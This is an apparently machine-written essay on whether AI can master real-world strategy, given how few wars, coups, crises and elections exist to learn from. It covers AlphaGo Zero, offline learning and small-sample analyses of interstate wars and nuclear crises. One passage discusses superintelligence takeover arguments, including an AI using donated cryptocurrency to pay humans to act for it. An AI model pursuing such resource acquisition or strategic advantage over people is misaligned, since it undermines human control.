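# Learning Strategy from Few Cases: Scarce Wars, Coups, Elections and Negotiations as Training Data

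## Learning by repetition and the shortage of strategic episodes

Strategy means choosing well when the result also depends on what other people choose. Generals, coup plotters, campaign managers and diplomats have always had to learn it from a small number of cases, including a few they lived through and more they read about. Artificial intelligence (AI) achieved its best-known strategic successes through repetition. Programs taught themselves Go, and soon afterwards chess, by playing millions of games, each with a clear result, and became stronger than any human player. One complete run of a contest, from opening to outcome, is called an episode, so a game of Go and the First World War each count as one. Unlike a game of Go, the First World War can't be repeated to produce more episodes.

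Staff colleges have long worried about how far people can get in strategy without that kind of repetition. The same question is now disputed for AI, because the answer bears on whether future systems could outwit people in politics and war as they already do in board games.

### What repetition did for Go

In self-play, a program improves by playing large numbers of games against versions of itself. The classic case is AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in October 2017. It plays Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo, the earlier DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had first trained on thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules and no human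 games.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training as a loop: play, score, adjust, repeat. At the centre sits a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. It takes in the position on the board and gives out a probability for each possible next move, *p*, and an estimate of who will win, *v*. The program plays a game against itself, and before each move it runs 1,600 short simulations of how play might continue, with the network steering it towards the promising lines. This search yields its own set of move probabilities, *π*, which usually favour much stronger moves than the network's first guess. When the game ends, the rules settle the score, *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The training procedure then adjusts the network's numbers, *θ*, to make this quantity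 as small as possible:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term grows when the network predicted the winner badly, and the second when its move probabilities differed from those the search produced. The third penalises extreme values of *θ* to keep the network from memorising the games it trained on. The adjusted network then guides a stronger search in the next round of games.

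The network started with random numbers, so its first moves were random. Over about three days the program played 4.9 million games, or roughly nineteen a second. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting player won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that used human data and had beaten leading professionals 60 to 0 online.

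The program's games also came to include much of what people know about Go. Standard corner openings, called joseki, appeared one after another, a progression that the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) likens to a human player's memories of discovering them. Later the program preferred corner sequences that nobody had known before. It did not learn in the same order as people, though, and was late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that beginners learn almost at once.

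The count of 4.9 million games leaves out much of the trial and error in training. If a game lasts 200 moves, then 1,600 simulations before each move make 320,000 per game, and the three-day run would have included about one and a half trillion. Each simulation tried a possible line of play, and the program could work out the resulting positions from the rules of Go. Some of this trial and error can be avoided. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a Go program from scratch with no search during training and reached about the level of AlphaGo, using seven graphics processors over five months. They still relied on self-play, which requires a game that a computer can play repeatedly and score unambiguously.

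A learner that cannot run trials has to rely on a fixed record. Behaviour cloning trains a model on the recorded choices of people, called demonstrators, to predict what they did in each situation. Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design on human games. It predicted expert moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

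Offline learning is more ambitious. The learner works out a way of acting from a fixed record, with no chance to try anything new, and aims to do better than the record where the record allows it. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, see it as a way to turn large datasets into decision-making systems for fields such as healthcare, education and robotics. The difficulty, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that the learner does not know what would have followed from actions nobody took, and cannot try them to find out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the approach when exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. Those conditions describe war well, but there are too few wars to make a large dataset.

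### One war at a time

Historians cannot rerun July 1914 with Austria-Hungary accepting Serbia's reply to its ultimatum, and nobody has built a simulator that reproduces politics as exactly as the rules of Go reproduce Go. That leaves the historical record, which by any count contains several orders of magnitude fewer wars than the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played against itself in three days.

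Each case is also worse training data than a game. Governments tend to attack when they expect to win, so relative strength is a confounder, a factor that affects both the decision to attack and the outcome, and it can make attacking look wiser than it is. Winners and losers write their own accounts and keep some papers closed. Weapons, states and voters change, so an old case may mislead about a new one, whereas the rules of Go stay the same throughout training.

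The rules of a game supply the judgment of who won, but the result of a war can be disputed. Egypt celebrates the October War of 1973 as a victory, although Israeli troops were on the western side of the Suez Canal when it ended. Before a learner can be given a +1 or a −1 for this episode, someone must decide what Egypt was trying to achieve. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) argue more generally in *Prediction and Judgment* that readily available statistical prediction makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, and that war may lack both.

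Lindsay wrote in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that AI depends on many opportunities for training, whereas war is rare and unpredictable. He also revived a concern of the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated missile shield. Parnas held that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the day it had to work. Ordinary military software became reliable because programmers repaired it in the field; in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

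### The argument from scarcity

Set out in steps, the case for doubting that AI will master strategy as it mastered Go runs as follows.

1. AI programs such as AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at games through vast numbers of complete, scored repetitions.
2. Wars and political contests supply few episodes. Confounders blur what caused each outcome, participants recorded them badly, and old cases lose their force as the world changes.
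3. Trials in the real world cost too much time, money and life to make up the number.
4. Records and other writing cannot take the place of trials.
5. So AI will not become superhuman at strategy in the way it did at games.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, warns that a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity. In a response that year, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong asked where such a system would learn to make plans that work. A chess program can generate its own data because checkmate is easy to recognise. The contributor claimed that no massive corpus of effective strategies exists for real-world goals and that developers cannot create one. Real experiments would be far too slow and expensive, where they are possible at all. The alternative is a model of the world good enough to predict how a proposed plan would turn out, but assuming such a model exists means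 assuming the ability in dispute.

The post adds that a chess program will never hire someone to drug its opponent, because no such move exists in its training. Real strategy has no list of legal moves, so even a large set of past cases would cover only a small part of what an opponent might do.

When asked in the comments how much data would be enough, the contributor guessed something like a quadrillion historical cases, by analogy with the number of word fragments in a language model's training text. That is surely the wrong comparison, because AlphaGo Zero needed only 4.9 million games and a word fragment is far smaller than a war. But the correction does little for the other side, since 4.9 million wars are unobtainable too. More usefully, the contributor said that they would change their mind if AI could reach the same accuracy with less and less training data, with no sign of levelling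 off.

The argument's conclusion can be read in two ways. "Not in the way it did at games" may mean only that AI cannot become superhuman at strategy through self-play, which steps 1 to 3 come close to showing. Readers often take it to mean that AI will not become superhuman at strategy at all. This also requires assuming that no other method would work, and step 4 covers only one of the alternatives.

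### Where the opponents attack

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise for programs like AlphaGo Zero. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on fast search instead, though it too needed a game with exact rules. The dispute is over how much the premise shows about other ways of learning. Language models can already pick up some tasks from a handful of examples in their instructions, and if that ability grew, AlphaGo Zero's need for repetition would be weak evidence about its successors. Sceptics reply that the ability covers a limited set of tasks. A related objection is that developers now train models by repetition on work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and parts of strategic skill, such as keeping a long project on course, might carry over from there. Participants in a later LessWrong discussion disagreed about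 whether the vaguer parts would carry over too.

The second premise is weakest where contests are small and frequent. A campaign gets only one election, but if it sends thousands of messages, it gets thousands of results.

A reply to the 2025 post disputed the third premise by pointing out that people had already given an AI system large sums in cryptocurrency, which it could use to pay humans to act for it. On this view, AI systems will soon be running a great many trials in the world, whether or not anyone designed them as training. Most objectors, including the same replier, argue most strongly against the fourth premise, saying that an AI can read everything people have ever written, including discussions of why plans worked or failed.

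Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, deny that more data or computing power would make AI fit for military command. They argue that machine learning works by induction, generalising from many cases, while command requires abduction, which is reasoning from a few puzzling signs to the explanation that best fits them. Neither, in their view, can substitute for the other. If they are right, a million recorded wars would not help, and the second and third premises are irrelevant. Their argument depends on the claim that machine learning can yield only induction, which is a strong claim to make about every system anyone might train.

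The best-known prediction in this area also rests on other grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Both predictions are narrower than the versions that circulate. Being persuaded to change an opinion or make a small donation does not count as acting against self-interest in their sense. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, so the essay makes no prediction about whether AI could outperform generals.

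Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction about forecasting on what they call irreducible error. Machines could pull far ahead at chess because people calculate slowly. In forecasting and persuasion, they think, much of the outcome is chance that nobody could foresee, and trained people already perform close to the limit. Elsewhere in the essay they accept something like the third premise. They say self-driving cars improved through a loop much like self-play, but it took over two decades, compared with hours for a game-playing program, because safety limited how fast each round could grow. They use this to explain slow progress in consequential applications, and their prediction about forecasting does not depend on it.

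The two positions therefore disagree about what more data would do. If scarcity is the obstacle, human strategists are badly undertrained, and a learner that got around the shortage might perform much better than they do. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no amount of learning would allow anyone to do much better than the best human forecasters. An AI that forecast elections far better than trained teams would refute them, but it would weaken the scarcity argument less, since predicting a contest is easier to practise than winning one. An AI that only matched the teams would be consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is also somewhat imprecise, because they admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for known human failings such as poor calibration, which means being more or less sure than the facts warrant.

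## How many wars, coups, crises and elections are on record

The number of strategic contests on record depends on what counts as one. The most carefully kept list covers wars between states and comes from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic effort to compile data on armed conflict. The project defines an interstate war as sustained battles between the armed forces of two or more states that cause at least 1,000 battle deaths (*Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*). Its list for 1816 to 2007 contains 95 such wars. The earliest began in 1823 and the latest, the invasion of Iraq, in 2003, so some studies of the same 95 wars give the period as 1823 to 2003.

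These wars differ enormously in size. The smallest only just reached the threshold, while the Second World War killed 16,634,907 people in battle by the project's figures. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, according to Aaron Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). The list stops in 2007, so it omits Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It also omits wars involving China and the South American states for much of the nineteenth century, because those states had no diplomatic relations with the main European powers. In *Wars are becoming less frequent* (2014), Gleditsch and Pickering prefer a rival list that includes such wars. Even that list very rarely shows more than three interstate wars under way in the same year.

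According to Clauset, there were about three times as many civil wars as interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, which would make nearly 300. Other lists have lower thresholds for inclusion. The Uppsala/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset starts in 1946 and includes any armed conflict involving a state that causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year. The International Crisis Behavior project covers confrontations between states since 1918 that brought "a heightened probability of military hostilities", whether or not fighting followed. It lists several hundred, including the Cuban Missile Crisis.

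The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne list several hundred coup attempts since 1950, which they define as overt, illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat a country's leader. They count an attempt as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. National elections are more common. If 150 countries vote every four or five years, there are more than 30 elections a year, and the total since 1945 is in the thousands. Wars, coups, crises and elections together might supply several thousand episodes, or roughly a thousandth of the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days.

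### Counting the same conflicts differently

The Correlates of War project also lists militarised interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, and this list is many times longer than its list of wars. States used force in 1,553 of the disputes, which Gleditsch and Pickering put at about two-thirds of the total, so the full list has around 2,300. Only 313 of the 1,553 involved any recorded deaths. In one dispute without recorded deaths, Canada seized four American fishing boats in May 1997 during a quarrel over salmon quotas. The captains appeared in court, paid a fine and got their boats back.

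The rules for separating one dispute from the next also make counts misleading. Incidents belong to the same dispute if they concern the same issue, happen in the same place and fall within six months of one another, and once a dispute becomes a war the coders stop counting new disputes. Each world war is therefore a single entry, while the quarrels over the Spratly Islands, about five square kilometres of land in the South China Sea, make up 12. The economic historians Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf used these data to argue that wars were becoming more frequent, but Gleditsch and Pickering counted actual wars and concluded that they were becoming less frequent.

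Many researchers instead treat each pair of states in a given year as one case. With 190 states there are 17,955 pairs, so fifty years of data would fill nearly 900,000 rows. The number of wars stays the same, however, and pairs do not go to war independently of one another. A single large coalition war fills many rows, including some for states that were on opposite sides but never fought each other, such as Finland and the United States in the Second World War.

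### What 95 cases can establish

Small-sample inference means drawing a general conclusion from few cases and working out how far wrong it could be. Suppose a historian goes through the 95 wars and finds that the side with the larger economy won 57 of them, or 60%. (The figure is invented, and it assumes that every war had a clear winner.) If the size of the economy made no difference, the larger one would win about half the time. The standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion *p* observed in *n* cases is

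*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which here gives 60% plus or minus almost 10 points, or from about 50% to about 70%. At the bottom of that range, economic size is useless for predicting the winner. At the top, the larger economy wins more than twice as often as it loses. The historian has read every interstate war in two centuries and still cannot tell these apart.

Researchers can also work out in advance how many cases they need. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect that really exists, and by convention they aim for 80%. To tell a true win rate of 60% from one of 50%, the number required is

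*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the 0.84 sets the risk of missing a real effect at 20%, and 0.1 is the gap between the two rates. With only 95 wars, the study would have about a 50% chance of detecting the effect. At the historical pace, the other 99 wars it needs would take about 190 years to arrive. If the true rate were 55%, the study would need 783 wars, and the wait would be more than 1,300 years.

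A factor that gave its owner victory in 80% of wars would be obvious from 95 cases. Most of the effects strategists argue about are probably smaller and depend on circumstances. If a historian thinks the value of attacking early depends on three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the enemy has allies, the 95 wars split into eight groups of about twelve. If the historian tests twenty irrelevant factors, on average one will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

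Even these calculations are optimistic, because they assume the 95 wars are independent. India and Pakistan have fought several times over the same territory, with many of the same institutions on each side, and the Second World War grew partly out of the First. The calculations also do not account for confounders.

### The dispute over the long peace

Scholars have struggled to tell from the same 95 wars whether war has changed since 1945, which seems a simpler question. Large wars between states have been rare in the period since, which historians call the "long peace". Optimists credit the spread of democracy, trade, alliances and international organisations, while sceptics think the rarity could be luck.

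Clauset tested whether luck could explain why large wars began less often after 1939. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which covers the top quarter of the list, or 24 wars. Nineteen of them began between 1823 and 1939, about one every 6.2 years, and ten of those began in the violent period from 1914 onwards. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

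War sizes follow something close to a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^(−*α*). Clauset estimated *α* at about 1.53 for the 51 wars with 7,061 or more deaths. With an exponent that low, the average war size does not converge, however many wars one observes. In Clauset's illustration, if Americans kept their present average height but their heights followed a power law, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and might well conclude that people were getting shorter.

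Clauset then built a model in which the distribution of war sizes never changes. It keeps the start dates of the 95 wars and gives each a size drawn at random from the real sizes. He ran it many times, and 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as quiet as 1940 to 2003. About 11% contained one as violent as 1914 to 1939. To find out how long the peace would have to last to count as a statistically significant trend, he extended both the simulations and the post-war pattern into the future until 95% of the simulated histories had more large wars than the pattern. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) gives the answer as another 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter.

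The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion about wars on the scale of the two world wars. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* he said that, given a historical average of one or two per century, they would have to be absent for 70 to 75 more years to show a decline. A rough calculation shows why the wait is so long. If such wars arrive at random twice a century, the chance of seeing none for *T* years is *e*^(−*T*/50), which does not fall below 5% until *T* reaches 150.

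Clauset's 62% is the chance of a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. For one particular 64-year period, a steady rate of 24 large wars in 181 years gives an expected 8.5, and the chance of five or fewer is about 15%. The 15% is the fairer figure if scholars had reasons to single out 1945 beforehand, and the 62% is fairer if they picked it because they noticed the quiet that followed. The test is also weak. If the rate of large wars had halved in 1940, the usual 5% test would have only about a 39% chance of detecting the change within 64 years. Clauset himself blames the long wait partly on the small sample. He says his results rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller one, and he told Nautilus, in *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*, that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten the wait.

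In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, the Oslo statisticians Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) looked at the same wars and came to a more hopeful view. They searched for a change-point, a date at which the distribution of war sizes shifted, and found that the most likely one was 1950, the start of the Korean War. Nygård told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that wars after Korea had killed a quarter as many people as wars before it. Hjort added that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

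Part of the disagreement comes from which wars each side uses. Clauset's simulations count wars above a high threshold, so their results depend almost entirely on the 24 largest. Cunen and colleagues modelled the sizes of all 95, so a drop among mid-sized wars also counted as evidence. A method that uses more of the data can detect a smaller change, but that change may be in ordinary wars, while the long peace refers mainly to the absence of enormous ones.

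The two sides also start from different assumptions. Clauset assumes that nothing changed and would abandon this only if the actual record looked very unusual under that assumption. The change-point method assumes that exactly one change occurred and estimates its date. Cunen acknowledges in her doctoral thesis, *Wars and Whales* (2018), that the method will produce a date even when nothing changed. As a safeguard, her team estimated the size of the change by comparing the 75th percentile of battle deaths before and after the break, and found a significant reduction. She wrote that they should perhaps have run a general test for any change first. She also planned to apply tests like Clauset's to her team's models, to see whether the disagreement came from the models or the methods.

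An earlier analysis by Hjort shows how much the choice of date matters. In a 2018 post on the University of Oslo's website, he analysed the 51 largest wars and found the clearest break on 7 February 1965, during the Vietnam War. The 14 wars after it were smaller than the 37 before it, with a p-value of 0.007, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance 7 times in 1,000. But that calculation assumes he chose the date in advance, when he chose it because the difference was largest there. His more general test for any change over time was not significant, and a version tuned to detect this kind of break gave a p-value of 0.06. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) criticises his method for allowing only one break and for assuming a mathematical form for the data.

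Hjort found a clearer decline when he divided battle deaths by world population. Clauset objects to this adjustment because it implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Dividing by population makes sense for measuring a person's risk of dying in battle, which may well have fallen even if the process that produces wars has not changed.

The evidence seems to favour some reduction in the size of interstate wars, but not strongly enough to date it or to be confident that enormous wars have become less likely. Cunen told Apollon, "We can already now say that the world has become a more peaceful place". In her thesis she was more cautious, describing the result as a way of generating hypotheses. The 95 wars also exclude civil wars, so they are not enough to establish whether the world as a whole is more peaceful.

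### Whether smaller events can make up the number

The natural reply to all this is that wars contain many smaller contests. If each of the 95 had 20 battles, there would be 1,900 cases, far more than the 194 that the historian needed. But battles in the same war share armies, weapons, commanders and industrial bases, so each one adds less than a fresh case would. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information. For groups of equal size it is

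*n*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the total number of battles, *m* is the number per war and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within a war. A correlation of 0 means that the result of one battle gives no clue to the others, and a correlation of 1 means that they all go the same way. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 1,900 battles are worth 1,900 / 10.5, or about 181 independent ones.

| Correlation within a war | What 1,900 battles are worth | Most that 95 wars could ever be worth |
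|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,900 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 655 | 950 |
| 0.5 | 181 | 190 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 |

The last column gives the limit as the number of battles per war grows. Each war can supply at most 1/*ρ* independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5 that is two per war, so even perfect sensor records of every skirmish would give the historian slightly fewer than 194 independent cases in total. The total depends heavily on the correlation, which nobody knows well and which surely differs from one question to another.

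The formula applies to factors that stay the same throughout a war, such as a country's form of government. For a factor that varies from battle to battle, such as which side held the high ground, a researcher can compare battles within the same war, and much of the shared background cancels out. Smaller events are therefore much better evidence about tactics than about strategy. Success in a smaller event is also different from success in the war. The United States won most of its large battles in Vietnam and lost the war, so a learner would have drawn the wrong lesson from the battles alone.

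Another problem is that small wars and disputes may differ in kind from large wars. The power law fits only wars with 7,061 or more deaths, which Clauset takes as a hint that different processes produce the smaller ones. He decided against adding civil wars to his sample because they have different causes and fewer of them become very large. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) supports that decision, arguing that civil and interstate wars escalate differently, which can explain why their sizes differ. If so, adding several hundred civil wars would make the estimates more precise, but they would no longer be estimates for interstate wars alone.

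Small disputes are still useful for studying how wars begin. PRIO's researchers hope to learn from them which crises escalate, and Nygård points out that conflicts rarely start overnight. But a model of escalation needs examples of both outcomes, and more than 2,000 disputes stopped short of war while only about a hundred became wars. Once the model has trained on a few hundred disputes that stopped short of war, adding more of them, such as quarrels over fishing, helps it learn very little about the disputes that became wars.

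A British general election has 650 constituencies, but when a government becomes unpopular, its candidates tend to lose votes almost everywhere at once. The constituencies give plenty of evidence about the effects of local differences, such as a popular candidate. A party's national strategy, however, is the same in all 650, so the election is close to a single case for studying the strategy's effect.

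## Finding out what causes victory from events nobody controlled

A government could not learn whether to strike first even from a list of ten thousand independent wars. Suppose 50 strong and 50 weak governments each face a hostile neighbour. The strong ones win 80% of the time and the weak ones 20%, whether or not they strike first. But 40 of the strong governments strike first, and only 10 of the weak ones do. The governments that strike first therefore win 34 of their 50 wars (68%), and those that wait win 16 of 50 (32%). A historian comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that striking first more than doubles the chance of victory.

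The confounder here is strength, but the 68% is still the right number for a bookmaker who hears that a government has struck and knows nothing else. The government itself needs its chance of winning if it chooses to strike. Statisticians write the bookmaker's number as P(win | strike) and the government's as P(win | do(strike)), where "do" means that somebody imposed the choice. If strength, *s*, is the only confounder and the historian has recorded it, the government's number is

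P(win | do(strike)) = Σ P(win | strike, *s*) × P(*s*) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50%

The same calculation for waiting also gives 50%, so the illusion disappears. The method fails if the historian has no record of strength, or if every strong government struck first, leaving none that waited. Either way, the historian has no good stand-in for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the same government had chosen differently in the same situation.

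### Why the wars on record are unusual

Governments also have some say in whether wars happen, so the wars we observe are not a random sample of those that could have occurred. The resulting distortion is called a selection effect. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard account of how disputes turn into wars, and that account implies a strong selection effect.

Suppose countries A and B both want a territory worth 100 to each. A would win a war 60% of the time, the winner would take the whole territory, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. If A were strong enough to win 80% of the time, that range would rise to between 70 and 90, and A would get more of the territory without fighting. Strength that both sides can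 see therefore changes the terms of the settlement but gives neither side a reason to fight.

So rational governments need a special reason to go to war, and Fearon offers two main ones. Governments have private information about their own strength or determination and an incentive to bluff about it, so they can disagree about which settlement is fair. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, for example when one of them expects to become much stronger.

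Obviously weak states usually give way without fighting, so their disputes never appear in the record of wars. Weak states that do fight often have some advantage that is hard to see, such as difficult terrain or a greater willingness to suffer, as North Vietnam had against the United States. Army size could therefore look like a poor predictor of victory in recorded wars, even if acquiring a larger army would greatly help almost any country.

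Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, extended Fearon's reasoning. He argued that participants would settle if they could see that a dispute was heading for war, so the final cause of the fighting must be something they could not observe beforehand. Researchers are unlikely to know more than the participants did. He compared this to poker, which would be pointless if each player always held the same cards and everyone knew them. He thought scholars may become good at anticipating crises, but will probably predict which crises become wars little better than chance.

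The formal support for this strong claim has weakened. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, reported a mistake in the original proof. Correcting it seems to make such theories harder to test, because large samples help less than the original proof implied. The claim also assumes that uncertainty is the main cause of war. Gartzke argued that commitment problems would cause only rare and very intense wars, while Robert Powell (2006) thought they might account for cases that uncertainty cannot. A rising rival is often visible years ahead, so if Powell is right, some wars should be easier to predict than a coin toss.

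### Does nuclear superiority help?

In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two articles that seemed to contradict each other. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) examined crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. Kroenig reasoned that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) examined compellent threats, which demand that an opponent change what it is doing, and called nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence".

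Kroenig took his cases from the International Crisis Behavior list and compared nuclear states with each other. Sechser and Fuhrmann used a new list of 210 compellent threats and compared states that had nuclear weapons with states that did not. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their later book, threats by nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time and threats by other states 32%. About 50 of the threats came from nuclear states, so the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points. A large nuclear advantage in the raw success rates is therefore unlikely, but the success rate may be the wrong thing to measure.

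In a blog debate that year, Kroenig (2013) argued that the list of threats was faulty because some results from it implied that militarily weaker states were better at coercion. An assistant professor at the University at Buffalo replied on the same blog, Duck of Minerva, that strong states might fail as often as weak ones because they ask for more. Suppose a war would leave a strong challenger with 80% of a disputed territory and a weak challenger with 20%. Each faces a defender who is equally likely to be determined or reluctant. A determined defender counts the cost of war as 1% of the territory, and a reluctant one counts it as 10%. The strong challenger can safely demand 81%, or gamble on 90%, which only a reluctant defender will accept. The weak challenger can safely demand 21%, or gamble on 30%. If both gamble, each succeeds half the time, although the strong state is asking for three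 times as much.

A thousand such crises would show no difference in success rates and would give no information about bargaining power. A researcher would need to measure the size of each demand, and the post's author thinks nobody has a good way to do that. His criticism applies to both articles.

Kroenig's result is also weaker than it first appeared, according to *Survivability not Superiority*, a draft reanalysis by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013). His data have 52 rows, but each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each side, and a victory for one means no victory for the other. That leaves 26 pairs, which a faulty label had grouped into 17. Correcting the label raised the p-value from 0.003 to 0.039, and a further correction for small samples raised it to 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

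Higgins and colleagues then questioned how Kroenig had classified some crises. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. Kroenig recorded a Soviet victory, citing Henry Kissinger's memoirs, while Higgins and colleagues called it a stalemate, partly because Chinese troops stayed on the island. After revising seven crises, they needed only about 5% confidence in their own classifications for the result to lose significance even at the looser 10% level. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the result's p-value was already 0.07, close to that threshold.

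The most serious problem is that the data allow few comparisons. In all but two of the 26 pairs, the state with the larger nuclear arsenal also had stronger conventional forces. Conventional strength and whether a state was a democracy together predicted nuclear superiority perfectly. The data contain no democracy with stronger conventional forces and a smaller arsenal. A statistical model can still estimate the effect of nuclear superiority, but the estimate comes from the model's assumptions about cases that never occurred. Higgins and colleagues found a steadier association between victory and the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from it because it rests on the same pairs.

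States also choose whether to build an arsenal. A reviewer in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15* pointed out that ambitious states, and states in dangerous surroundings, are more likely to develop nuclear weapons. Ambition and danger could also affect how their threats turn out.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, accept neither side's conclusion. They count only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, three of which plausibly succeeded. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. They think the outcome is generally unpredictable when both states knew about the nuclear risk and stayed in the crisis anyway. An advantage should matter more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan in 1945, because the target had no chance to back out beforehand. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) similarly argues that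 findings conflict because crises work in different ways. If so, an average over all crises is of little use to a leader in a particular one.

### Do democracies win because they are democracies?

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies are unusually good at winning wars. In their data, democracies won 93% of the wars they started, against about 60% for dictatorships. They reasoned that elected leaders start only wars they expect to win because they fear losing office after a defeat, and that soldiers from democracies fight with more initiative and better leadership.

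The two explanations have different consequences for a government that wants to win wars. If democracies win mainly because they pick easy fights, becoming a democracy would not help a country that is attacked. A dictator could get the same benefit by choosing opponents more carefully. Only the claim about soldiers implies that democracy makes an army better once the fighting starts.

Michael Desch, in *Democracy and Victory* (2002), argued that the type of government hardly affects who wins wars. He thought many of the wars were unfair tests, because one side was far stronger or because democracies won alongside a dictatorship that did much of the fighting, as the Soviet Union did against Germany. Reiter and Stam replied that Desch was discarding evidence and that their statistical models already accounted for power. Removing the disputed wars makes the rest easier to compare but leaves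 a very small sample. If they are kept, the result depends on whether the model adjusts correctly for wealth, allies and everything else that distinguishes democracies.

In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009), Alexander Downes reanalyzed Reiter and Stam's data. He added the wars they had left out because they ended in a draw, and he put states that joined a war later in their own category, where Reiter and Stam had counted them as original targets. Democracies were then no longer significantly more likely to win. The 93% also came from only about 15 wars, so one more defeat among them would have lowered it by more than six points. Downes discusses Lyndon Johnson, who escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965 despite poor prospects, partly because he feared that losing the country would hurt him politically, so elections can evidently push leaders into bad wars as well as keep them out.

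Overall, the evidence still fits the idea that democracies start wars more carefully, but it only weakly supports the idea that democracy itself causes victory.

### Numbers or the way armies fight

Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) has a better design for the related question of whether material strength or how forces are used decides battles. Biddle reported that standard measures of strength, such as population and military spending, predict the winners of wars not much better than a coin toss. He put more weight on what he called the modern system, in which attackers spread out, use cover and move in small groups while other units fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Defenders using the system arrange themselves in depth and hold troops in reserve.

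To test this, Biddle looked for battles in which his theory and its rivals predicted different results. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines after years in which attacks with similar weapons had failed. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans opposite them but still failed to break through a deep defence. These cases are more informative than a random battle because the side with the material advantage did worse than its advantage implied, which a confounder that favours the richer army cannot explain.

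He also used a computer simulation of a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces destroyed an Iraqi armoured unit with very few losses. He reran the battle with the Iraqis' mistakes corrected, or with some American technology removed, and either change greatly increased American losses. These reruns are real interventions, but only on the simulated battle, so their results are only as reliable as the simulator's rules.

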